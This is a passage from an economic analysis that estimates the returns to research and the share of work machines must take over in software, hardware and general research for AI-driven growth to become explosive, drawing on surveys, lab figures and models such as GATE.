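The lab-equipment model measures research input as real spending, whereas Bloom and colleagues measure it as the number of people that spending could hire. If real wages rise by 2 percent a year, the 5.15 percent annual growth in their measure since 1948 corresponds to about 7.2 percent annual growth in real spending, and r falls from 0.27 to 0.20.

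The conversion between the two measures takes four steps.

1. Measured in people, the idea production function is g_A = L_R^λ · A^(−β), where L_R is the number of researchers.
2. Real spending is R = w · L_R. On a balanced path the real wage w is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)).
3. Substituting L_R = R/w gives g_A = R^λ · A^(−β − λ/(1−α)).
4. Diminishing returns are therefore steeper when the input is spending, and the returns r' in these units satisfy 1/r' = 1/r + 1/(1−α).

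An r of 0.32 measured in people becomes 0.21 measured in spending, and the strength of the lab-equipment loop falls from 0.53 to 0.35. Output then grows 1/(1 − 0.35), or 1.53, times as fast as population. The result is the same for an economy whose research uses only people, because both equations describe the same history, in which research money was spent hiring researchers at rising wages.

If the loop strength is x with r measured in people, it is x/(1+x) with r measured in spending, which is below the threshold of 1 for any positive x. Estimates from historical spending data will therefore fall below the threshold in any economy that grew steadily with human researchers, however high the returns to research are. A value below 1 in such data is not evidence against an explosion after automation.

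The right measure of r depends on what research spending will buy. If machines take over research tasks and each machine does the work of a fixed number of people, research input grows with the number of machines, and r should be measured in people. This assumption is built into the task models, so they need an r measured in people, such as 0.32. If research keeps its present mix of people and equipment, the correct r is 0.21.

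### Equipment that the count leaves out

Dividing the whole research budget by wages treats money spent on equipment as if it had hired people. Equipment usually becomes cheaper relative to wages, so the true research input has grown faster than the series shows, and r is lower than estimated.

The correction is probably small for the economy as a whole. If equipment took a tenth of research spending and wages rose 2 percent a year faster than equipment prices, research input grew by 5.35 percent a year instead of 5.15, and r falls from 0.27 to 0.26. The correction could be larger for computing, because its price has fallen so quickly. If computing took 5 percent of the budget and became 25 percent cheaper every year relative to other goods, research input would have grown by about 6.5 percent a year and r would be 0.22. The shares and prices are illustrative, and the calculations assume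 that laboratories pay for each input according to what it contributes.

The omission matters much more for AI software, because counting authors leaves out all the computing they used. In the computer-vision data, an r of 1.45 implies that the number of authors grew by about 64 percent a year. Suppose the computing for their experiments doubled every six months and had a weight of one third in research, which is about the weight Besiroglu and colleagues found for that field. Combined input would then have grown by about 89 percent a year (both rates continuously compounded), and r would fall to 1.04, only slightly above 1.

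Erdil and colleagues list this among the ways to get research input wrong. Another is counting too narrow or too broad a group of researchers. For chess programs, one could count only the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow count starts near zero and grows much faster, which gives a lower estimate of r. In principle, one could choose between measures by testing which predicts progress best, but Erdil and colleagues find that often no measure does significantly better than leaving research out.

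### Falling average talent

The number of American researchers grew partly because many more people went to college. If most of the ablest people were already going into research, the newcomers were less able on average, and effective research input grew more slowly than the number of researchers. Correcting for this raises the estimate of r.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, while the share of the workforce in research tripled. In their model, people decide whether to go to college and then whether to do research, based on what they can earn. The main evidence on ability comes from a survey that follows college graduates over time. Researchers who left for other work had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin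 of a research career are less productive than the average researcher. Almost all of the decline comes from the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who do research has fallen, which raised average ability slightly.

They calculate that separating this decline from true diminishing returns makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high. Long-run growth is proportional to r in these models, so r also rises by a factor of 1.85, which would raise 0.32 to 0.59.

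That is probably too much. A fall of 49 percent over 57 years is about 1.2 percent a year. Subtracting this from research input growth of 5.15 percent a year raises r by a factor of only 1.3. The factor would be 1.85 if the uncorrected input had grown by 2.6 percent a year. A headcount usually grows more slowly than spending on intellectual property, which may explain much of the difference.

Bloom and colleagues also recognized that if college graduates became less able on average, their average wage understates the rise in pay for a graduate of constant ability. As a rough correction, they let wages grow by an extra 1 percent a year, which lowers β from 3.1 to 2.5 and raises r to 0.40. This covers most of what Ekerdt and Wu measure, so applying both corrections would count the effect twice. An r of about 0.4 seems the most defensible corrected figure, with 0.59 as a high estimate.

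The size of the decline in ability is also uncertain. The survey covers only 1992 to 2017, and Ekerdt and Wu extended it back to 1960 by adding census data and assuming a particular shape for the distribution of ability. They also use earnings to measure how productive someone is at research. Their conclusion has some outside support from a study they cite, which found that the average IQ of doctoral students in Denmark fell substantially as the number of places expanded.

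### From human researchers to AI

The talent correction changes the forecast for AI more than the forecast for people. A country that doubles its number of researchers has to recruit from a weaker pool, so in the short run it gets less than the corrected r implies. A laboratory can avoid this by running more copies of its best AI researcher, so the corrected figure of 0.4 or more is a better guide for AI than 0.32.

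Returns could also be lower for automated research because identical copies may have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, which would reduce λ. The estimates already include duplicated work among people with different training, but the data contain no groups of identical researchers, so they can't show how large this effect would be.

Both estimates also come from a limited range of research input. Between 1948 and 2014, US research input rose about 30-fold while TFP rose only 2.5-fold. Chip density rose more than a million-fold while the research input behind it rose 18-fold. The chip estimate therefore shows how β behaves over a very wide range of technology, and here β has been low for decades. But neither estimate covers a thousandfold rise in research input, the case that Trammell warns about. The speed of the rise matters too. The number of human researchers grew slowly enough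 for each generation to build on the last, and a sudden increase would put more weight on λ and less on r for many years.

Because λ is poorly measured, the speed of the response is uncertain even where r is not. Two economies can both have an r of about 0.32, one with λ = 1 and β = 3.1 and the other with λ = 0.4 and β = 1.25. A hundredfold rise in research input initially makes technology grow 100 times as fast in the first and about 6 times as fast in the second, although both end up with the same level of technology. Aggregate historical data can hardly distinguish between the two cases.

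## How near the economy is to the threshold

The estimates of r turn into a threshold once they go into the four-term condition from the network model:

EC = f_Y + f_S · r_S + f_H · r_H + f_A · r_A/(1−α) > 1

Each f is the share of human work that machines have taken over in goods production (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) or general research (A). Davidson and colleagues use returns of about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general research. With a capital share of 0.4, the four terms at full automation are 1, 1, 5 and 0.53, which sum to 7.53. If machines do the same share of the work in all four areas, growth becomes explosive when that share passes 1/7.53, or about 13 percent.

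If machines work only in software and hardware research, the threshold is 17 percent of the work there. For hardware research alone it is 20 percent, and for software research alone it is about 100 percent. The table shows how these thresholds change when one return varies and the others stay at their original values.

| Where machines do the work | r_S = 1, r_H = 5 | r_H = 3.3 | r_H = 1 | r_S = 1.8 |
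|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 13% | 17% | 28% | 12% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% | 23% | 50% | 15% |
| Hardware research alone | 20% | 30% | 100% | 20% |
| Software research alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 56% |

Hardware supplies two thirds of the total, so the 13 percent threshold depends mostly on chips. Removing the software and hardware terms raises the all-sector threshold to 65 percent, the same as in the single-technology model. With those terms included, the returns to general research, which economists have studied most, hardly affect the threshold. Any r_A between 0.21 and 0.4 gives an all-sector threshold of 13 to 14 percent.

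The returns to software also matter little for the all-sector threshold, but they determine whether software research could grow explosively on its own. Raising r_S from 1 to 1.8, the top of the range that Ho and Whitfill estimated, lowers the all-sector threshold by about one point. With r_S at 1.8, software research could grow explosively alone once machines did 56 percent of it, but at the chess estimate of 0.825, it could not do so even if it were fully automated.

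The hardware figure, r_H, also has to stay high enough throughout the explosion. EC falls back below 1 once r_H drops below about 2.5 with 20 percent automation in every sector, or below about 4.1 with 15 percent. Forethought starts from an r_H of 5, which counts all the inputs to hardware research, and lowers it to 3 by assuming that people's thinking makes up 60 percent of those inputs. It then roughly doubles the figure, to about 6, because better chips also let companies train more capable models, and settles on about 4 to allow for ideas getting harder to find. At that value, 15 percent automation in every sector gives an EC of 0.98, just short of explosive growth.

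### How much of the work machines do today

In a Cobb-Douglas bundle, f is the share of spending on a sector's work that goes to machines. Cunningham and colleagues apply this to AI laboratories, assuming that laboratories pay for each input according to what it contributes. A laboratory could then estimate f_S from its accounts by dividing its spending on running AI systems for research by the sum of that spending and its researchers' pay. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on this spending.

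The closest published figure comes from OpenAI, which reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for its own coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Because a share cannot exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less, but OpenAI did not give the final share. If computing costs a laboratory twice as much as its researchers, a final share of 1 percent would imply an f_S of 2 percent, and a final share of 10 percent would imply 17 percent. That cost ratio is in line with a 2024 estimate that salaries were about a third of the cost of training a model.

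AI companies more often publish figures about code. Anthropic, for example, reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Such figures are weak evidence about f. Writing code is only part of research. If it makes up a fifth of the value of researchers' work, f_S is at most 0.2 even when AI writes every line. People still decide what to build and check the result, and their time is part of the cost of each line. As code gets cheaper, laboratories write code that was not worth writing before, so the number of lines grows faster than their value.

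In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that AI had raised their productivity about fourfold. In a broader survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold. All these figures are self-reported. A randomised study by METR in 2025 found that AI made experienced open-source programmers less productive, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

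A productivity gain implies a minimum share of tasks that machines perform, because with θ below 1, automating a given share raises effective labour only up to a ceiling. With θ = 0.5, a 1.4-fold gain requires machines to do at least 15 percent of the tasks, a twofold gain 29 percent, and a fourfold gain 50 percent. These shares exceed the 13 percent threshold, but that does not show that the condition is met, because the condition depends on the effect of adding more AI labour. That effect can differ greatly between two laboratories with the same productivity gain. A laboratory exactly at the minimum would have so much AI labour that adding more would achieve nothing, and its software loop would have a strength of zero.

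Tests of ability are even harder to convert into f. When Anthropic compared its models with its researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research, Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 percent of the time, and the 2025 models did better 50 percent of the time. According to system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI, recent models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. Cunningham and colleagues note that benchmark problems differ from the problems of training a real model.

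The evidence for goods production suggests a very small f_Y. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8 percent and productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. If chips multiply 3.3-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, AI labour grows about tenfold a year, or a thousandfold over three years. A thousandfold rise that adds 0.8 percent to output implies an f_Y of about 0.002, and one that adds 1.4 percent implies about 0.003. Firms may be slow to adopt AI or wrong about its effects, but these values are around one-fiftieth of the 13 percent threshold.

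Spending on AI is another check on how near the economy is to the threshold. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy from the research organisation Epoch AI, sets its starting share of automated tasks so that the model reproduces the actual share of GDP spent on computing. By the same logic, an economy with 13 percent automation in goods production would spend 13 percent of labour's 60 percent share of output, or about 8 percent of output, on AI systems. Spending of this kind would be visible in the national accounts of an economy moving toward broad automation.

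For hardware research, the term that matters most, the evidence that Cunningham and colleagues collect includes no comparable measure.

### Is the software loop strong enough by itself?

Cunningham and colleagues don't need f_S because they measure how much research speeds up when models improve. For a fixed stock of computing, their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled every year, in the sense that reaching a given capability takes a third of the computing it took a year earlier. Staff and computing for experiments have also roughly tripled, so the return is 1.
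2. The effect of efficiency on capability comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In past models, a 1 percent increase in computing went with a rise of about 0.065 points. Better algorithms should have the same effect if they are equivalent to more computing.
3. The effect of capability on research is the unknown. For the product to exceed 1, one extra ECI point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or 15 percent.

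Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that scores 16 points lower. In early 2025, studies did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. If the gain has since reached fourfold, each point was worth about 9 percent, well below 15 percent. That implies a loop strength of 0.56, while the gains from METR's survey imply 0.14 to 0.28. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that speeds up without more people or computing.

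How far the loop strength is below 1 depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and several studies give different estimates of that rate. The table shows the loop strength for each estimate, assuming research effort triples every year.

| Algorithmic efficiency grows each year | AI makes engineers 1.4 times as productive | 2 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (training the largest models) | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
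| 3-fold | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold (all software improvements) | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold (all software improvements, newest estimate) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The loop strength exceeds 1 only when the fastest progress is combined with the largest productivity gain, and that combination is probably too generous. If running AI systems counts as a research input, research effort has recently grown faster than threefold, which lowers the return. The ratio of growth rates also overstates returns in young fields, as it did for chess. The fourfold gain applies only to engineers, who are one input to research among several. If people account for a third of research, making them four times as productive raises research effort 1.6-fold, and the loop strength in the threefold row falls from 0.56 to 0.19.

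The estimate also has an important bias in the other direction, because it is an average over 16 points and the benefit of each point has probably been rising. Suppose the gain really was fourfold and half of it, in proportional terms, came with the last four points. Each of those points would then have been worth about 17 percent, more than the 15 percent required. The loop could therefore have crossed the threshold near the end of the 18 months without the average showing it. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to keep rising and do not rule out an acceleration in the near future.

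Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who wrote the paper with seven others, describe its calibration as very loose and a first draft in a note for METR (2026). They list several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data or computing, but find none of the evidence for these overwhelming. The calculation is more useful for showing what laboratories should measure than for estimating how close they are to the threshold. A careful experiment on how much a new model speeds up research compared with its predecessor would be more informative than all the surveys.

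Another problem for a software explosion is that new algorithms may need new chips to pay off. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability is

C = min(A, T) · T

where A is the quality of algorithms and T the computing used for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the laboratory has more chips. A software explosion on fixed hardware would stop there, however high r_S was. But laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. If computing stopped growing, they would have reason to look for a different kind.

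Even a weak software loop reduces the amount of automation needed in the rest of the economy. If software contributes between 0.14 and 0.56 to EC, and goods production and general research contribute almost nothing, hardware research has to contribute the remaining 0.44 to 0.86 to reach the threshold of 1. Machines would then need to do between 9 and 17 percent of the work of designing chips and the equipment that makes them if r_H is 5, or between 13 and 26 percent if r_H is 3.3. A laboratory would learn more about how near the economy is to the threshold from chip designers than from its own programmers.

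### What Forethought's probabilities mean

Forethought gives rough probabilities that progress would accelerate if AI had already taken over all the work of improving AI.

| Feedback loop | Estimate of r | Probability that it accelerates alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6 | 50% |
| Chip technology | about 4 | 65% |
| Chip production | above 1 | 80% |

For software and chip technology together the probability is about 75 percent, and for all three loops about 90 percent.

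We can infer little from these figures about how near the economy is to the threshold, because they assume complete automation. They concern the returns in the four-term condition, but today's shortfall is mostly in the automated shares. They also exclude regulation and other human obstacles, which Forethought says would make acceleration less likely. Forethought calls the article a rough research note and has less confidence than usual in its conclusions.

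At face value, the r values imply more certainty than the probabilities do. A chip-production loop with an r above 1 crosses the threshold alone, so the three loops together should be sure to accelerate. If the loops succeeded or failed independently, there would be an 83 percent chance that at least one of software and chip technology would accelerate alone, and a 97 percent chance with chip production included. Forethought's combined figures are lower because the loops are likely to be strong or weak together. Treating such estimates as correlated seems right, and the same applies to the sum of 7.53.

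Other forecasts concern the step that Forethought assumes. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. Combining this with Forethought's 50 percent for software gives about a 30 percent chance of a software explosion soon afterwards, before allowing for human obstacles. In a METR study from August 2025, experts and experienced forecasters considered a narrower question, whether the yearly growth of effective computing (chips multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median forecaster 8 percent. The METR forecasts predate the models of 2026, which have changed many people's expectations.

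### How soon after the threshold

Davidson and colleagues simulate economies above the threshold, starting from current trends in AI progress. The singularity comes after about 16 years with 15 percent automation in every sector, about 9 years with 20 percent, and about 6 years with full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere. In Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, it takes about 40 years, because their model treats all progress as one technology and some tasks remain unautomated for decades.

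A formula helps explain why these dates are so early. On a path to a singularity at date T, every growth rate eventually equals a constant divided by the time left, T − t. Let z be that constant for AI labour.

1. Software growth is proportional to Z^(λ·f_S) · S^(−β_S). For it to rise in proportion to 1/(T − t), the constant for software must be r_S · f_S · z − 1/β_S. Hardware and general technology follow the same rule.
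2. New chips come out of output, so the constant for the stock of chips is the constants for output and hardware efficiency added together, minus 1. For ordinary capital, it is the constant for output minus 1.
3. Adding these up in the same way as in the derivation of EC gives (EC − 1) · z = D, where D = 1 + 1/β_S + 1/β_H + (α + 1/β_A)/(1−α).
4. Since AI labour grows at z/(T − t), the time left is

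T − t = D / [(EC − 1) · g_Z]

The formula assumes that depreciation is negligible and that all three technologies are speeding up. With λ = 1 and the returns above, D is 8.2. The next table applies the formula to the three simulated cases, assuming the economy is already on its explosive path and AI labour grows tenfold a year, about the present rate. Percentages are continuously compounded.

| | 15% everywhere | 20% everywhere | All software research, 5% elsewhere |
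|---|---|---|---|
| EC | 1.13 | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Simulated time to singularity | 16 years | 9 years | 6 years |
| Time left by the formula | 27 years | 7 years | 11 years |
| Output growth on this path | 49% a year | 53% a year | 7% a year |
| Hardware efficiency on this path | 4.7-fold a year | 4.9-fold a year | 12% a year |

In the two cases of broad automation, AI labour can grow tenfold a year through its own feedback only if output grows by about 50 percent and chips improve nearly fivefold each year. Output grows by a few percent a year, and transistor density has grown by about 35 percent a year. If we start the same path from hardware that improves by 35 percent a year, the singularity is about 120 years away with 15 percent automation and 32 years away with 20 percent. So the early dates depend a good deal on how fast AI is already growing.

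That momentum depends on rising investment. For the stock of AI chips to keep growing 3.3-fold a year while chips improve by 35 percent and output grows by 3 percent, the share of output spent on chips has to rise about 2.3-fold every year. If it began at 1 percent, it would reach 100 percent in less than six years. The network model's condition assumes a constant share. If the share stopped rising now and chips wore out at 30 percent a year, the rate *GATE* cites, the stock's annual growth would fall from 3.3-fold to 1.9-fold after one year and 1.5-fold after three. Faster output growth or hardware improvement could make up the difference, but it would have to come before the investment boom ended.

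Local opposition may also slow investment. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of it, and that cancellations over three years totalled $85 billion.

The case led by software is less exposed to this objection. Its path requires output to grow by only 7 percent a year, because nearly all of the growth in AI labour comes from software running on existing chips. Its weak point is r_S, which must be above 0.67 for growth to be explosive, since the other three terms add up to 0.33 with 5 percent automation elsewhere. The chess estimate of 0.825 is high enough, but if r_H were 1 instead of 5, r_S would have to exceed 0.87 and the chess estimate would be too low. The six-year date also assumes that complete automation arrives at once. On the formula's path, software efficiency is growing about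 55-fold a year when the singularity is six years away, compared with threefold now. AI researchers would have to nearly quadruple the exponential growth rate of software efficiency as soon as they took over, and Trammell's limits on parallel research could prevent that.

The parallelization parameter, λ, matters here as much as in the simpler models. If λ were 0.5 in every field and r stayed the same, D would rise from 8.2 to 14.7 and each date from the formula would be 1.8 times as far away, but the thresholds of 13 to 20 percent would not change. Davidson and colleagues include a slower variant of their simulation in an appendix, so even within their own framework the dates are much less certain than the thresholds.

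### Adding limits and adjustment costs

*GATE* treats investment and physical limits in more detail. In one module, investment buys chips and research on software and hardware. In another, computing automates tasks, and in a third, the automated tasks raise output, which finances more investment. A hypothetical planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of consumption over time. The share of output spent on chips can therefore rise when automation makes this worthwhile, which the simple condition does not allow.

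In *GATE*, research spending produces software and hardware improvements directly, as in the lab-equipment model. Chips, software and hardware efficiency all grow with output, so if we ignore the model's limits and the complementarity between tasks, growth is explosive when

f_Y · (1 + r_S + r_H) > 1

With returns of 1 and 5, the threshold is 14 percent. Neither research field needs AI researchers, because money is enough to expand research. Treating money as enough is optimistic while research depends on people, since much of the extra money goes to higher wages. The paper suggests lowering λ to represent this bottleneck.

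Automation in *GATE* depends on the size of the largest training run, adjusted for better algorithms and for computing used when the model runs. The automated share of tasks stays at its starting value until this adjusted computing reaches a first level, then rises in proportion to its logarithm until, at a second level, machines can do every task. The "FLOP gap" is the distance between the two levels, measured in factors of ten. Training computing has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. At those rates, they would together cover a gap of 10,000 in about three and a half years. Starting from almost no automation, the economy would pass 13 percent after about six months, or after about a year if the gap were 100 million.

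If the world works like this, a low f today would be weak evidence that the threshold is far away. But the calculation assumes that firms use AI for every task as soon as it can do it, and that the ability to automate grows smoothly with computing. The survey of executives suggests that firms have been much slower to adopt AI. The paper also lists factors it omits that could make its timelines too short, such as the data AI needs to learn practical work. It cites an estimate that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs only a few steps beyond present ones.

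Adjustment costs make it expensive to expand quickly. A new chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build and bring into production, and rushing the whole industry raises prices. In *GATE*, the cost of adding chips rises with the rate of expansion raised to a power χ, which the paper puts above 2. For illustration, with χ = 3 and a scale factor of 1, expanding the stock by 30 percent in a year costs a third more per chip than buying slowly, and doubling it costs 2.3 times as much per chip.

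Such costs delay an explosion but do not prevent it. In the formula for the time left, they replace the 1 at the start of D with χ. With χ = 3, D rises from 8.2 to 10.2, so the time left before the singularity grows by about a quarter, while the threshold stays at EC = 1. This result assumes that the cost formula holds for extremely fast expansion, where nobody has tested it.

Ceilings on technology end the explosion. *GATE* multiplies the growth of hardware and software efficiency by the fraction of the possible improvement that remains, measured on a logarithmic scale. If chips can become at most 1,000 times as efficient as they are today, the growth of their efficiency is half what it would otherwise have been once they are about 32 times as efficient, and zero at the ceiling. The model also caps total computing at 2 × 10^38 operations a year, the amount that very efficient chips could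 perform using 1 percent of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. Reaching this cap would take roughly 7 million billion Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2024, so it is unlikely to matter until long after growth has become extraordinary. A ceiling on hardware efficiency could matter much sooner, because the low thresholds depend on chips continuing to improve as fast as they have.

*GATE* leaves out general research, the fourth term in EC, because including it would produce hyperbolic growth for many parameter values, and a planner cannot sensibly weigh infinite future consumption. *GATE* notes that this may make its estimates too conservative. Without general research, models of this kind usually predict that growth levels off once machines do all the work. At 13 percent automation everywhere, however, general research contributes only 0.07 to EC, so leaving it out matters much less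 for whether the economy reaches the threshold than for what happens long afterwards.
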